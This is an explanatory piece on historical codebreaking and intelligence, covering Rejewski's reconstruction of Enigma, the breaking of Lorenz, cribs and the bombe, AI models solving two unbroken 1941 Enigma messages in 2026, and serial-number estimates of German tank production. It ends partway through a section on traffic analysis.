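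In December 1932, French intelligence gave the Poles the German key lists for September and October of that year. Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher office, was selling such documents to Captain Gustave Bertrand of the French service. The lists contained the plugboard settings, which made S known.

If the entry wiring is known too, only N and Q remain, or 131 bits. Rejewski moved the known parts to the left-hand side of each equation and called the results U, V, W, X, Y and Z. Multiplying neighbouring results together allowed him to eliminate Q:

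VW = T⁻¹ (UV) T, where T = N P N⁻¹

Relabelling the letters of UV according to T produces VW, and the same relabelling turns VW into WX. A few dozen relabellings satisfy each condition, but T must satisfy both. Once T is known, there are 26 possible versions of N, which differ only in how far one face of the rotor is turned relative to the other.

At first, the method failed. UV, VW and the other products should have had the same cycle lengths, but they didn't. Rejewski had assumed that the army's Enigma connected its keys to the rotors in keyboard order, beginning QWERTZU, as the commercial version did. The mistake took up so much time that the bureau nearly abandoned the work. Around the turn of the year, he guessed that the army had used alphabetical order, and the first test succeeded.

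There are 26! possible orders, so this guess supplied 88 bits. The intercepts had ruled out keyboard order but did not indicate what to try next. The British codebreaker Dilly Knox got stuck at the same point, and his first question when he met the Poles in July 1939 was about the entry wiring. Welchman wrote in *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe* (1986) that Knox had been close to success but missed a guess that seems obvious in retrospect. Rejewski later found that he could have deduced the order instead of guessing it.

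The key lists also helped because they covered September and October, which fell in different quarters, and the Germans changed the order of the rotors every quarter. A different rotor was therefore on the right in each month, and Rejewski could use the same method to find the wiring of both. He then worked out the third rotor and the reflector with little trouble. He settled the remaining details using a German instruction manual that included a real plaintext with its settings and ciphertext, which later editions replaced with a made-up example.

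### Why the French did not succeed

Rejewski considered the French documents decisive, but the French had them first. *From Poznań to Bletchley Park*, by Durand-Richard and Guillot, reports that Bertrand photographed the Enigma manuals in November 1931 and sent them to the French cipher service, which replied that it could do nothing against the machine, even with the documents. The British declined to share the cost, so they received none of the later material.

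Foucrier (2023), in *Why the French military cryptanalysis failed to break Enigma*, found in the army's archives that the French had hardly tried. The head of the army's Cipher Section thought Enigma was unbreakable, and his staff threw the intercepts away. The army had stopped teaching cryptology at its war college in 1919 and cut the section to 13 people in 1921. It filled the posts with officers who had distinguished themselves in the infantry, cavalry or artillery, and their superiors praised their codebreaking whatever the results. The section also competed with Bertrand's office, which didn't seriously try to break Enigma either. The Poles, by contrast, had run a codebreaking course for mathematics students who spoke German and hired three of them, including Rejewski.

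Some of the harshest testimony comes from Bertrand, who despised the rival section, but Welchman also thought the French had not tried. Foucrier adds that no French codebreaker showed genius. That is harder to judge, because they couldn't have shown it on messages that had been thrown away. The documents didn't contain the wiring, and the plugboard settings were useful mainly to someone who had already turned a day's intercepts into equations. Foucrier points out that a lack of academic training can't be the whole explanation, because the British codebreaker John Tiltman managed without it.

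### One message, typed twice

Tiltman's greatest success was against the Lorenz machine, which the British called Tunny. A teleprinter represents each character by five symbols, each a dot or a cross, which allows 32 characters. The machine generated a long string of characters, the keystream, and added it to the plaintext one symbol at a time. Two like symbols make a dot and two unlike symbols make a cross:

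P (• × × • ×) + O (• • • × ×) = C (• × × × •)

Adding O again turns C back into P, so the receiver deciphers by repeating the operation.

If an operator uses the same keystream for two messages, adding the two ciphertexts cancels the keystream and leaves the sum of the two plaintexts. The codebreaker tries a likely word in one message and checks what text it produces in the other. In an example from Tutte's *FISH and I*, LONDON in one message produces IMPENE in the other. This suggests IMPENETRABILITY, whose remaining letters reveal more of the first message. If each plaintext carries 1.5 bits per character, two unrelated plaintexts contain 3 bits for each position, while their sum can supply up to 5, so a long enough pair can in principle be solved.

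On 30 August 1941, two long messages from Vienna to Athens began with the same 12 letters, HQIBPEXEZMUG. The British suspected that these letters gave the starting positions of 12 wheels. An operator had typed the same report twice, with different spacing, punctuation and corrections. If the two versions had been identical, adding the two intercepts together would have produced only dots and revealed nothing about the text. The small differences shifted the versions out of alignment, so the text Tiltman had read in one helped him predict the other.

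Tiltman had long experience with additive ciphers. In India in the 1920s, he had removed long additive keys from Russian messages, according to *Brigadier John Tiltman* (2007), a biography published by the US National Security Agency. In *The "Tunny" Machine and Its Solution*, Tiltman recalls that the two German messages took him about ten days. He couldn't tell from the sum which plaintext belonged to which ciphertext until the shorter message ended. Adding each plaintext to its own ciphertext then gave him 3,976 characters of keystream.

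### A period of 41

For three or four months, Tiltman's colleagues could not work out what kind of machine had produced the keystream. One of them then gave a copy to Bill Tutte, a young recruit. Tutte took the first of the five symbols from every character, which made a single stream of nearly 4,000 dots and crosses. He had learned in training to write out such a stream in rows of equal length and look for patterns that repeat down the columns. If the length of a row is a multiple of the number of positions on a wheel, all the symbols in a column come from the same position on that wheel.

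The 12-letter groups offered a clue to the length. Eleven of the letters each seemed to have 25 possible values, but the last had only 23. Tutte had little faith in his idea for testing both numbers at once but thought he should look busy, so he multiplied them and wrote the stream in rows of 575.

Few patterns repeated vertically, but many repeated along a diagonal, so the rows were one symbol too long. Rows of 574 gave plenty of vertical repeats, five or six symbols long. Since 574 is 14 × 41, Tutte tried rows of 41, and the result was better still.

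The stream was the sum of the outputs of two wheels. The first had 41 positions and moved with every character, while the second had 43 and sometimes stood still. Whenever the second wheel contributed a run of the same symbol, the sum reproduced part of the first wheel's pattern, either unchanged or with its two symbols swapped. Such runs were common because the Germans had put too many of them in the second wheel's pattern, and the wheel's pauses made them longer.

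The whole research section then analysed the other four streams and found the rest of the machine.

| Wheels | Number of positions | When they move |
|---|---|---|
| Five chi wheels | 41, 31, 29, 26, 23 | With every character |
| Five psi wheels | 43, 47, 51, 53, 59 | All together, when the 37-position motor wheel shows a cross |
| First motor wheel | 61 | With every character |
| Second motor wheel | 37 | When the 61-position wheel shows a cross |

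By coincidence, 574 is a multiple of 41. But the clue that led Tutte to 575 was sound, because the fifth chi wheel has 23 positions and 575 is a multiple of 23. If he had missed the diagonal, he would presumably have tried the other streams, and rows of 575 would have worked on the fifth. He remarked that people would then have credited him with pure analytic reasoning instead of undeserved luck.

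### What the intercepts could not supply

The 12 Lorenz wheels have 501 positions in total, each a dot or a cross, so 501 bits describe all their patterns. Tiltman's keystream contained 19,880 such symbols, about 40 times as many. During the months when the research section made no progress, it had plenty of data but didn't know what structure to look for.

The reconstruction also depended on German mistakes. Tutte thought the Germans would have got away with either the repeated message or the poor wheel patterns, but not both. His view is supported by what happened early in 1942, when his method failed on about 1,000 characters of keystream from another pair of messages because the Germans had improved the patterns. But by then the British knew how the machine worked, and they found other ways to recover the new patterns.

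For Enigma, the bought plugboard settings and the guessed entry wiring accounted for 125 of the 256 bits in the equations. Rejewski also relied on the theory of permutations and on the operators' frequent use of aaa. He later described a method that would have worked, at least in theory, without the key lists. It needed two days with the same rotor settings but different plugboard connections. If the Germans had chosen among the 105,456 rotor settings at random each day, the Poles would have needed about 380 days of intercepts for an even chance of finding two such days. The calculations would also have been long, and Rejewski doubted his superiors would have kept paying for them with no guarantee of success.

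## How did guessed words and operators' habits break Enigma?

In July 1939 the Poles told the British and the French how Rejewski had reconstructed the army's Enigma and how it was wired. After that, the British codebreakers lacked only the key, which the Germans changed every day. By 1940 an operator used three rotors from a set of five, connected ten plugboard cables and set a lettered ring around each rotor. A notch in the ring determined when the next rotor moved.

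| Part of the key | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of rotors | 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 | 5.9 |
| Starting positions of the rotors | 26³ = 17,576 | 14.1 |
| Ring settings | 26² = 676 | 9.4 |
| Ten plugboard cables | 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 47.1 |
| Total | about 10²³ | 76.5 |

Only two of the three rings count here, because the left-hand rotor has no neighbour to move.

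If German is about as redundant as English, 24 letters of ciphertext are enough in theory to determine all 76.5 bits of an Enigma setting. Many messages were several times longer. The obstacle was the search, because a computer testing a billion settings per second would need 3.4 million years to try them all. Counting letters was little help against the plugboard. In 1939 Turing proposed a machine for counting letters, but Codes and Ciphers' *The vulnerabilities of the Enigma machine and how these were exploited* argues that it was probably never built and would have worked only if the codebreakers already knew all or nearly all of the plugboard connections.

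The Poles had shortened the search in 1938 with the bomba, a machine made of six linked copies of Enigma. It ran through all 17,576 rotor positions in about two hours, work that Copeland estimates would have taken a person 200 hours. The bomba relied on the German habit of enciphering each message key twice. In December 1938 the Germans added two rotors to the original three, which raised the number of rotor orders from 6 to 60, and the Poles could read messages only on the one day in ten when the original three were in use. On 1 May 1940 the German army and air force stopped enciphering the message key twice, and the Polish methods stopped working on nearly all their networks. Turing had already designed a machine that relied on cribs, or guessed words, instead.

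### Placing a crib

A crib is only useful if the codebreaker knows where in the message it belongs. Enigma's reflector helps with this because it makes the machine swap letters in pairs, so the machine never enciphers a letter as itself. A crib is therefore in the wrong place if any of its letters matches the ciphertext letter above it. The table shows the place name ROSENOW tested against an invented ciphertext, WEKRSOTRNB.

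| Crib starts at | Ciphertext | Crib | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter 1 | WEKRSOT | ROSENOW | O in sixth place |
| Letter 2 | EKRSOTR | ROSENOW | None |
| Letter 3 | KRSOTRN | ROSENOW | S in third place |
| Letter 4 | RSOTRNB | ROSENOW | R in first place |

This example is tidier than most. A 14-letter crib could start at any of 69 places in an 82-letter message. At a wrong place, each letter has a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding a clash, so the chance that all 14 do is (25/26)¹⁴, or 58%. About 40 of the 69 places therefore survive. The test gives less than one bit of information, and codebreakers relied much more on knowing that a phrase usually came at the beginning or end of a message. Longer cribs rule out more places, and a wrong place for a 50-letter crib survives only 14% of the time.

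### What the bombe tested

Once the crib is in place, each of its letters forms a pair with the ciphertext letter above it. Bletchley Park called a diagram of these links a menu. The second row of the table gives the following links, numbered by their place in the crib:

1. R–E
2. O–K
3. S–R
4. E–S
5. N–O
6. O–T
7. W–R

Three of them form a loop: R is linked to E, E to S, and S back to R.

The codebreaker now assumes a rotor order and starting position and guesses R's partner, the letter that the plugboard swaps with R. Suppose it is A. At the first place, the plugboard turns R into A, and the rotors and reflector turn A into, say, G. The lamp that lit up was E, so E's partner must be G. At the fourth place, E enters the rotors as G and comes out as, say, M, so S's partner is M. The third place leads from S back to R, so M must come out as A. If it comes out as L, R has two partners, which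 is impossible, so the guess was wrong. If all 26 guesses fail, the rotors cannot have been in that position.

The bombe, which Turing designed for Bletchley Park, carried out this test electrically. It could reject a rotor position before the codebreakers knew any of the plugboard connections, which account for 47 of the key's 76.5 bits. They could also work out the ring settings later, provided that the middle rotor didn't move during the crib. It moves during about half of 14-letter cribs, so they sometimes had to use a shorter stretch or allow for the movement. This left 60 × 17,576 rotor settings, or about a million, to test for each place where the crib might go.

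One loop is a weak test, because at a wrong rotor position about one of the 26 guesses passes it by luck. Each extra loop connected to the first cuts the number of wrong guesses that pass by a factor of 26. With three loops, the bombe would stop at about 26 wrong positions for each rotor order, and staff could check those by hand on a replica Enigma. A seven-letter crib like the one above would produce far too many stops.

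Gordon Welchman's addition, the diagonal board, made weaker menus usable. It relied on plugboard connections working in both directions, so if E's partner is O, then O's partner is E. If the rotors in the example had turned A into O at the first place instead of G, E's partner would be O. The board would then immediately apply O's connection to E in the other part of the menu, where O is linked to K, N and T. Any contradiction there would also rule out the guess. The board was a grid of wires that joined each possible connection to its reverse, so current followed all the consequences of a guess at once. Copeland calls the two-way plugs "a fatal simplification" by the Germans. The diagonal board would have been useless if the cables had worked in only one direction.

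The bombes came into use in the summer of 1940. By 1942 Bletchley Park was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month.

### Where the cribs came from

At first, the British got cribs only from captured or stolen messages for which they had both the plaintext and the ciphertext. Once they could read some messages, they learned which phrases to expect in others. Codes and Ciphers gives two typical openings. One was VONVONBDUU, which means "from" (twice) and the abbreviation for the commander of U-boats. The other, common in early messages, was ANX, which is "to" followed by the X that served as a space. Weather stations sent reports in the same format at the same times each day, and a forecast might contain the 16-letter crib WETTERVORHERSAGE.

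When the Germans sent the same message in both Enigma and a weaker cipher that the British could read, the plaintext of the weaker version gave them a crib for the Enigma version. Bletchley called such a pair a kiss. According to NOVA Online's *Mind of a Codebreaker*, kisses made the work very easy but were infrequent. Weather reports were one important source of kisses. U-boats shortened their observations using a codebook and enciphered the result on Enigma. A shore station then broadcast the observations in a weather cipher that the British could read. After British sailors recovered the codebook from a sinking U-boat in October 1942, Bletchley could work backwards from the broadcast to what the U-boat's operator had typed.

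The British could also get the Germans to send a particular phrase. The Royal Air Force laid mines at chosen positions, and German naval stations then sent warnings that gave those positions. The planners avoided positions whose grid references contained a 0 or a 5, since the Germans spelled those digits in more than one way. This practice, known as gardening, is an early example of what is now called a chosen-plaintext attack, in which the codebreaker decides what the sender will encipher.

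American codebreakers used the same idea against a Japanese naval code in May 1942. They had read enough to know that Japan was about to attack a place called AF, which Joseph Rochefort's team in Hawaii believed was Midway Atoll. Some in Washington doubted this. The team sent instructions to Midway by undersea cable, which the Japanese could not intercept. The garrison followed them and reported by radio, in plain English, that its water distillation plant had broken down. The Japanese soon sent a message saying that AF was short of fresh water.

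The false report was meant to test a hypothesis the codebreakers had already formed, not to reveal a key. The reply was strong evidence because it would have been very unlikely if AF were somewhere else. If the odds on Midway were even beforehand, and the chance of such a report about any other place in those few days was one in a thousand, the reply would raise the odds to about 1,000 to 1. The codebreakers had needed months of work before they could ask a question that one bit would settle.

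### The Herivel tip

After the Polish methods failed in May 1940, the British depended on operators' bad habits until the bombes arrived. John Herivel, a young mathematician in Hut 6, which worked on army and air force Enigma, had predicted one of these habits about two months before the Polish methods failed.

At the time, an operator began each message with three unenciphered letters of his own choice, which showed where he had set the rotors to encipher the message key. Herivel pictured an operator at the start of the day who was "a lazy fellow, or in a tearing hurry" and might put the rotors into the machine before setting the rings. If he then closed the lid and used whatever letters he saw in the windows, they would be close to the day's ring settings, which were part of the key.

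Codebreakers could not have recognised a single careless operator, but if several on the same network did this, the three-letter groups in their first messages would cluster around the same ring settings. Herivel hoped this clustering would cut the 17,576 possible ring settings to 20 or 30, which amounts to 9 to 10 bits of information.

Clusters can occur by chance, so their size matters. If 20 operators chose their letters at random, two of them would be within one place of each other in all three windows about once every three or four days. Three would all be that close together only about once in two years. So a pair would have been a weak hint, but a group of three or more would have been worth several hours of testing.

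Hut 6 tested the idea every day, but at first it never worked. Then, during the German attack in the west in May 1940, David Rees noticed on a night shift that several groups were very close together. By morning he had found the right rotors and ring settings for Red, the main key of the German air force. According to Copeland, regular reading resumed on 20 May. From then on, Hut 6 broke each day's Red key, usually on the same day.

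Herivel made the prediction without data on how German operators behaved. He relied on knowing how the machine was set up and imagining what a tired or hurried operator would do. The two months of failure partly support his prediction, because they show that chance did not regularly produce the clusters. They also show that the habit was not universal, and the codebreakers could not have known in advance when it would appear.

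### Predictable keys

Operators also chose message keys that were easy to guess. Some used letters next to each other on the keyboard, such as ASD, while others used initials, swear words or a girlfriend's name. The codebreakers called guessable choices "Cillis", after one such girlfriend, according to NOVA Online. The operator sent three letters unenciphered and then enciphered three more as the message key, so an opening such as BER suggested that the key was LIN. A correct guess reduced 17,576 possible message keys to one, which is 14.1 bits of information, and provided a three-letter crib for the enciphered key.

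Operators also had a habit of leaving the rotors where they had stopped at the end of one message and starting the next from there. The codebreakers could then count back through the first message to find its starting position. A 78-letter message, for example, turns the right-hand rotor exactly three times and normally moves the middle one three places, so if the next message starts at LEA, the first probably started at LBA. For most other message lengths, the answer depends on where the right-hand rotor's notch is. The notches differed from rotor to rotor, so a guess that worked could also help identify the rotor.

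The staff who wrote the key lists never put a rotor in the same position on two consecutive days, according to Codes and Ciphers' *The first breaks into Enigma in Bletchley Park*. The rule was presumably meant to make the settings more varied, but a codebreaker who knew the previous day's rotor order had to consider only 32 of the 60 possible orders.

Mavis Lever, another Bletchley codebreaker, noticed that a message didn't contain a single L. A random text of 200 letters has only about a 1% chance of missing at least one letter of the alphabet. She realised that the operator had been told to send a dummy message and had just kept pressing L, which Enigma could never encrypt as itself. The whole plaintext was therefore a crib, and the codebreakers used it to work out the wiring of a new rotor.

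### Two messages from 1941

Computers can easily search the million rotor settings, but some wartime messages remained unbroken because nobody had a crib that worked or enough clean text to break them without one. One of them, known as MVUEH after its first five letters, dates from 10 July 1941. The quartermaster's radio station of the SS Totenkopf division received it, and every attempt to break it since 2005 had failed.

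In September 2026 Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra whether it could break any of the unbroken messages on the Crypto Cellar Research website. The model itself chose the message MVUEH, according to *The MVUEH Break* (Weierud, 2026). Frode Weierud, the codebreaking historian who runs the site, confirmed that the model's solution was correct.

According to the project's own case study, *MVUEH* (2026), the message was attractive because a second copy existed, its header was intact and people had already solved related messages. The enciphered text was only 82 letters long, so judging possible solutions by how closely they resembled German was risky. The model treated the message as probably related to the next one in the station's log, which Alex Shovkoplyas had broken in 2017. That message contained the repeated place name ROSENOW ROSENOW, which the model used as a 14-letter crib. It then wrote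 an Enigma simulator and its own version of the bombe, and searched for settings that fitted.

In the solved message, the sender asks for the route of march, reports being in Rosenow and requests an immediate reply by radio. The text is almost identical to the message that Shovkoplyas had solved, except that *Bitte* ("please") is misspelled and the signature appears only once. But the key, including the order of the rotors, was completely different from the others in use that day. Perhaps the recipient couldn't read the first version and the sender tried again with another key, though the surviving messages don't show whether this happened.

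The crib alone could not have identified the key. If a wrong setting produces random letters, about four combinations of rotor order, starting position and plugboard will fit a 14-letter crib at any given place. With 40 possible places, there would be about 170 false solutions, ignoring movements of the other rotors. The remaining 68 letters provide about 218 bits of redundancy, far more than enough to rule these out. The two surviving copies disagree in places, so the solver also had some freedom to correct letters, but even replacing any ten of the 82 would add only about 87 bits of uncertainty.

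The header provides another check. It records the starting position GTA and the enciphered message key KCI. With the recovered settings and the rotors at GTA, KCI deciphers to RWD, the position from which the message itself deciphers. The message doesn't determine the left-hand ring setting, so all 26 possibilities can be tried against the header. If the solution were wrong, one of them would still fit by chance about once in 676 cases.

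Weierud suggests that earlier attempts to break the message may have failed because the published transcription contained several errors and because the left-hand rotor moved at the 72nd letter, which happens in only about one in eight messages of this length. Both problems are worse for a method that scores the whole text than for a crib. Only the 14 letters the crib covers have to be correct, although the rest of the message must still make sense afterwards.

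Weierud estimates that the model did in two days what would have taken a human researcher weeks or months, and he finds it most astonishing that it worked entirely on its own. However, it relied on a great deal of earlier work. Rejewski and others had worked out how Enigma was wired, Weierud and his colleagues had published the messages, and Shovkoplyas had solved the one that contained the crib. All of this had been available for nine years, so the model added the choice of target, the right connection between two messages, and the programming and persistence to test it. It had also found references to the original radio messages in Germany's federal archives, but in a comment on Schneier's *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (2026), Weierud doubted that those files mattered to the solution.

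The same comment reported that a second message, 63 letters long and from 31 July 1941, was solved on 20 September 2026 with the help of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, a signature that occurs very often in the collection. *Kryptologové jsou v šoku. AI vyřešila zprávy z druhé světové války* (Kurfürst, 2026) reports that a person gave Claude more hints than GPT-6 Astra had received. A 14-letter crib has 50 possible places in a 63-letter message, and about 29 of them would pass the test for clashes, but a signature is most likely to be at the end.

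## How did serial numbers reveal how many tanks Germany was building?

German factories marked tanks, gearboxes, tyres and other equipment with serial numbers so that the army could order the right spare parts and trace faults to their source. In early 1943, the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy in London began using these markings to estimate German production. *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II* (Ruggles and Brodie, 1947) describes the work and compares the results with German records.

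Statisticians have since simplified the task into a textbook exercise, the German tank problem. An army has N tanks, numbered from 1 to N, and its enemy captures k of them at random. The highest serial number among the captured tanks is m, and the enemy wants to estimate N.

### The average gap

Suppose that the captured tanks have the numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60. The army has at least 60 tanks and probably more, since capturing the very last one would be a coincidence. France (2026), in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*, derives an estimate from the gaps. There are 18 unseen numbers below 19, then 20, 1 and 17 in the gaps up to 60. That makes 56 unseen numbers in four gaps, an average of 14. The stretch above 60 is probably much like the others, so the estimate is 60 + 14 = 74. In general, k gaps contain m − k unseen numbers, so

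N ≈ m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1

Once the highest number is known, the lower numbers give no more information about N, as O'Neill (2022) proves in *The distribution of order statistics under sampling without replacement*. Whatever N is, the other three tanks are equally likely to be any three below number 60. The lower numbers can still help to test whether the captures were random.

An analyst might instead double the middle number of the sample, but this can give an impossible total, lower than the highest serial number captured. In an example from Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, the enemy captures 15 of 271 tanks, and the highest number is 242. Doubling the middle number gives an estimate of 231 tanks, while the gap formula gives 257.

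Over many random samples, the formula's estimates average exactly N. Their typical error (standard deviation) is roughly N/k, so four times as many captures cut the error to about a quarter, whereas they would only halve the error of an ordinary average. The table assumes that the highest captured serial number is 1,000. If the true total were above the limit in the last column, there would be less than a 5% chance of capturing no number above 1,000.

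| Tanks captured | Estimated total | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,499 | 4,470 |
| 4 | 1,249 | 2,110 |
| 10 | 1,099 | 1,350 |
| 20 | 1,049 | 1,160 |
| 50 | 1,019 | 1,060 |

The statistician Leo Goodman tried the method on office furniture at the University of Chicago, as *Bayesian Estimation of the Size of a Population* (Höhle and Held, 2006) recounts. The highest number on 31 randomly chosen items was 2,787, which gives an estimate of 2,876. Goodman's secretary eventually found records showing that the true total was 2,885. The estimate was off by 9, while the typical error for a sample of that size is about 90, so its accuracy was partly luck.

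### A probability for every total

Bayes' rule gives a probability for each possible total instead of a single estimate, but it needs a prior. Höhle and Held start with a flat one, which treats every total as equally probable. If there are N tanks, the chance of capturing a particular set of four is one divided by the number of possible sets, C(N, 4). The most probable total is therefore 60, the smallest one possible, and the probability falls steadily above that. The mean is

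(m − 1)(k − 1)/(k − 2) = 59 × 3/2 = 88.5

The mean of 88.5 is higher than 74 because the total cannot be below 60 but could be far above it. It has a 20% chance of exceeding 100 and a 2.5% chance of exceeding 200. These large totals raise the mean but have little effect on the median, which is 75. The standard deviation is about 50. The gap formula is right on average over many samples from one army, whereas 88.5 is the average over all the armies that could have produced this sample.

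The flat prior contributes to the long tail because it makes a total of 10,000 as likely beforehand as a total of 75. After one capture, it gives no usable answer because the probabilities add up to infinity. After two captures with a highest number of 60, the median estimate of the total is 118, but the mean is infinite.

More captures soon outweigh the prior. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) gives an example in which the true total is 20 tanks. After three captures, the most probable range is 15 to 25, and nine more narrow it to 19 or 20. Höhle and Held use 48 surviving account numbers, the highest of which is 1,812, to estimate how many customers the head office of a failed Irish bank had in 1885. A flat prior gives a mean estimate of 1,850. A prior centred on 2,000, as if a former employee had remembered roughly that many, raises it only to 1,852.

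If an analyst thinks every total from 1 to 1,000 tanks is equally likely, the analyst starts with about 10 bits of uncertainty. Capturing four tanks with serial numbers 19, 40, 42 and 60 removes just under four of those bits.

### Learning how the factories counted

The wartime analysts had to find out most of what the textbook problem assumes. To estimate production from a serial number, they had to know which series it belonged to, where that series began, whether the factory skipped numbers, what period the series covered and whether the captured equipment was typical.

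Analysts started with about 2,000 tyres from supply dumps in North Africa and aircraft shot down over Britain. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the date. One of the letters had up to 12 values, so it stood for the month. Dunlop's letters from January to December were TIEBRAPOLNUD, which is DUNLOP ARBEIT ("Dunlop work") backwards. Another firm, Fulda, used FULDAMUNSTER.

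The month code of Continental, the largest maker, was harder to work out. Its letters could spell BRAUNSCHWEIG, the city where it had its central offices, but sorting the tyres by serial number put the letters in a scrambled order. The analysts doubted that a firm would use a code its staff needed a code book to read. If each month instead had its own band of serial numbers, serial order might not match the order of the months. When more tyres arrived, the gaps between months were no more variable than the gaps within them, so the numbers formed one continuous series and the scrambled order was correct.

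The sample also overrepresented aircraft tyres, which made up nearly 60% of it but only 15% of production, so the analysts treated them separately. By July 1944 they had markings from more than 11,000 tyres, and they estimated that production in early 1943 was 175,500 a month. German records show an average of 186,100 a month for that year. Other Allied estimates had ranged from 900,000 to 1.2 million.

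The analysts collected about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, mostly from captured documents such as log books and repair records. Each type of tank had its own series of numbers, and a central authority assigned each maker one or more bands within it. Different models never shared a block of 100, so whenever a factory switched models, it left the rest of the current block unused.

Analysts could estimate from the captured serial numbers how many numbers in the blocks were unused. If every block had been full, each quarter of a block would have held about 25% of the captured numbers. For the Mark II tank, the shares from the lowest quarter to the highest were 42%, 33%, 15% and 10%. If the lowest quarter was always full, the blocks were about 60% full on average (25/42), and counting every number in them would have overstated production by about two thirds.

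The chassis numbers needed this correction, and Ruggles and Brodie describe the average-gap method only for the moulds that shaped the tyres on tank wheels. Scientific American, however, writes that the Allies used exactly that method for their tank estimates.

Gearbox numbers were easier to use, because each type of tank had only one or two unbroken series. Once the analysts had allowed for replacements, the gearbox from one new tank was as useful for updating an estimate as a large sample of chassis numbers. By January 1945, they knew how many Mark V tanks, or Panthers, Germany had built in November. Dates on other parts helped them work out when a factory had assembled a tank. If a tank captured in December had parts dated from June to October, the factory had probably finished it in November.

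After 1940, German makers replaced their names on tanks with three-letter codes. Krupp's Magdeburg works merely filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped "bqo" on them. Army inspectors also kept their old stamp numbers, which linked the new codes to known factories. When a V-2 rocket fell in Sweden, Allied analysts found an inspector's stamp, 109, on its nozzle. They used their files to link the stamp to artillery shells with the maker's code "aux", then traced other stamps on that maker's ammunition back to items from 1938, when only Polte, in Magdeburg, made that kind of ammunition. After the war, the Allies confirmed that Polte had made the nozzle.

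### How accurate were the estimates?

The first tank report concluded that Germany had built no more than 14,000 tanks in total, when the accepted estimate was about 40,000. Ruggles and Brodie compare monthly production in three cases:

| Month | Tanks built, from German records | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate from conventional intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
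| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

Later accounts often reduce this record to one monthly average. Some give 246 tanks estimated against 245 built, while Lee and Miller's *Generalizing the German Tank Problem* gives 256 against 255. The three months in the table average 247 estimated and 245 built, but these averages are close because the monthly errors cancel out. The estimate for June 1940 was 39% too high, and the one for June 1941 was 10% too low.

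The comparison is also a little unfair to conventional intelligence, because its figures date from August 1942, whereas the serial-number analysts began work in 1943 and had the benefit of hindsight. But a year or so of hindsight cannot explain why the older estimates were more than four times too high. According to Ruggles and Brodie, spies and prisoners had supplied so many contradictory reports that an analyst could find support for any figure. Analysts relied instead on what seemed reasonable, and Germany's early victories had led them to expect enormous production.

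### Two Panthers

Shortly before D-Day, the Allies heard rumours that Germany was building Panther tanks in large numbers. The British had only two to examine, one captured by the Russians and one by the Western Allies. Ruggles and Brodie count 48 rubber-tyred wheels on each tank. Each tyre was marked with the number of its mould, and the analysts knew from their earlier work that makers numbered their moulds from 1.

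All 48 tyres on the tank captured by the Russians came from one plant. Their mould numbers ran from 1 to 9, and each number appeared at least three times. If the plant had used a tenth mould equally often, there would have been less than a 1% chance of that mould's number not appearing. The other tank had tyres from three makers. The analysts had about 20 tyres from one of these makers, and the highest mould number was 77, so the gap formula gave an estimate of about 80 moulds.

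British wheel makers told the analysts how many tyres a mould could produce. The analysts subtracted a share for replacements and divided the remaining wheels among new tanks. As a check, they worked out how many moulds Germany used for each Mark III, IV and VI tank it built, and applied those ratios to the Panther. Both methods gave an estimate of about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. German records show that factories built 276 that month.

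Getting within 2% was partly luck. Estimating the number of moulds from 20 tyres typically gives an error of about 5%, and the allowances for replacements and for how hard the factories were working added more error. The mould numbers came from the two tanks, but the rest of the calculation depended on British manufacturing experience and on what the analysts had learned from thousands of other markings.

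### When the numbers mislead

The first V-2 report estimated that Germany had built at least 670 rockets by mid-September 1944. The real figure was 1,900. The estimate was too low because many early rockets were experimental models numbered in a separate series, and none of those had been fired at England or Belgium. Capturing more rockets from the known series would not have revealed the other one. Later estimates used at most 25 rockets and were never off by more than 17%.

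Several factories can cause the same problem. In *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories*, Miller, Sharma and Yang (2024) imagine two factories that have built equal numbers of tanks, and a sample of four tanks with serial numbers 5, 22, 114 and 124. If all four came from the first factory, it built about 150 tanks and the total is around 300. But if the second factory's numbers began at about 105, each factory built only about 30 and the total is around 60.

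With enough captured tanks, an analyst can split their serial numbers at the widest gaps and estimate each factory's output separately. This works only if the sample includes tanks from every factory. With five equal factories, ten random captures miss at least one factory 48% of the time, but 30 do so less than 1% of the time. In one of Miller and colleagues' simulations, five factories had built a total of 500 tanks, and the typical error with ten captures was more than 500 tanks. The estimates are far better, even with fewer captures than factories, if the analyst knows that the factories are the same size and how large the gaps between their series are.

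Biased collection caused the worst errors for armoured vehicles. The estimates for assault guns, guns mounted on tank chassis, were 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943 because field teams had neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks. A separate analysis of the guns themselves gave the right level of production, but the division did not adopt it.

Even an accurate count of components can give the wrong number of finished weapons. The numbers on complete V-1 flying bombs were too complicated to interpret, so the analysts counted components and estimated that Germany had built 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944. Germany had probably finished no more than 6,000, because it was short of sheet metal for the final assembly. The estimate didn't match how fast Germany was launching the bombs, but nobody could explain the difference until later.

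The simplest defence is to stop numbering in order. If a factory gives each tank a random number between one and a million, analysts can infer the size of the range from the highest number captured, but almost nothing about production. O'Neill notes that armed forces now disguise their serial numbers. Disguising them would have been somewhat inconvenient for the Germans, because their spare-parts catalogues identified each model by a range of chassis numbers.

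## What can be learned from messages that cannot be read?

Each German Enigma message began with an unenciphered header that identified the sender and the key to use. British listeners could read the header even when nobody could break the message. Metadata are facts about a communication other than its content, such as its sender, receiver, time, length and place. Traffic analysis means drawing conclusions from metadata without reading the messages.

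### Welchman's coloured pencils

Soon after Gordon Welchman arrived at Bletchley Park in September 1939, Dilly Knox sent him to an empty school building to study these headers. Welchman's *The Hut 6 Story* (1982) gives a typical example, to which the British intercept operator had added the frequency and the time of interception.

| Item | Example | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 4760 kilocycles | The radio network |
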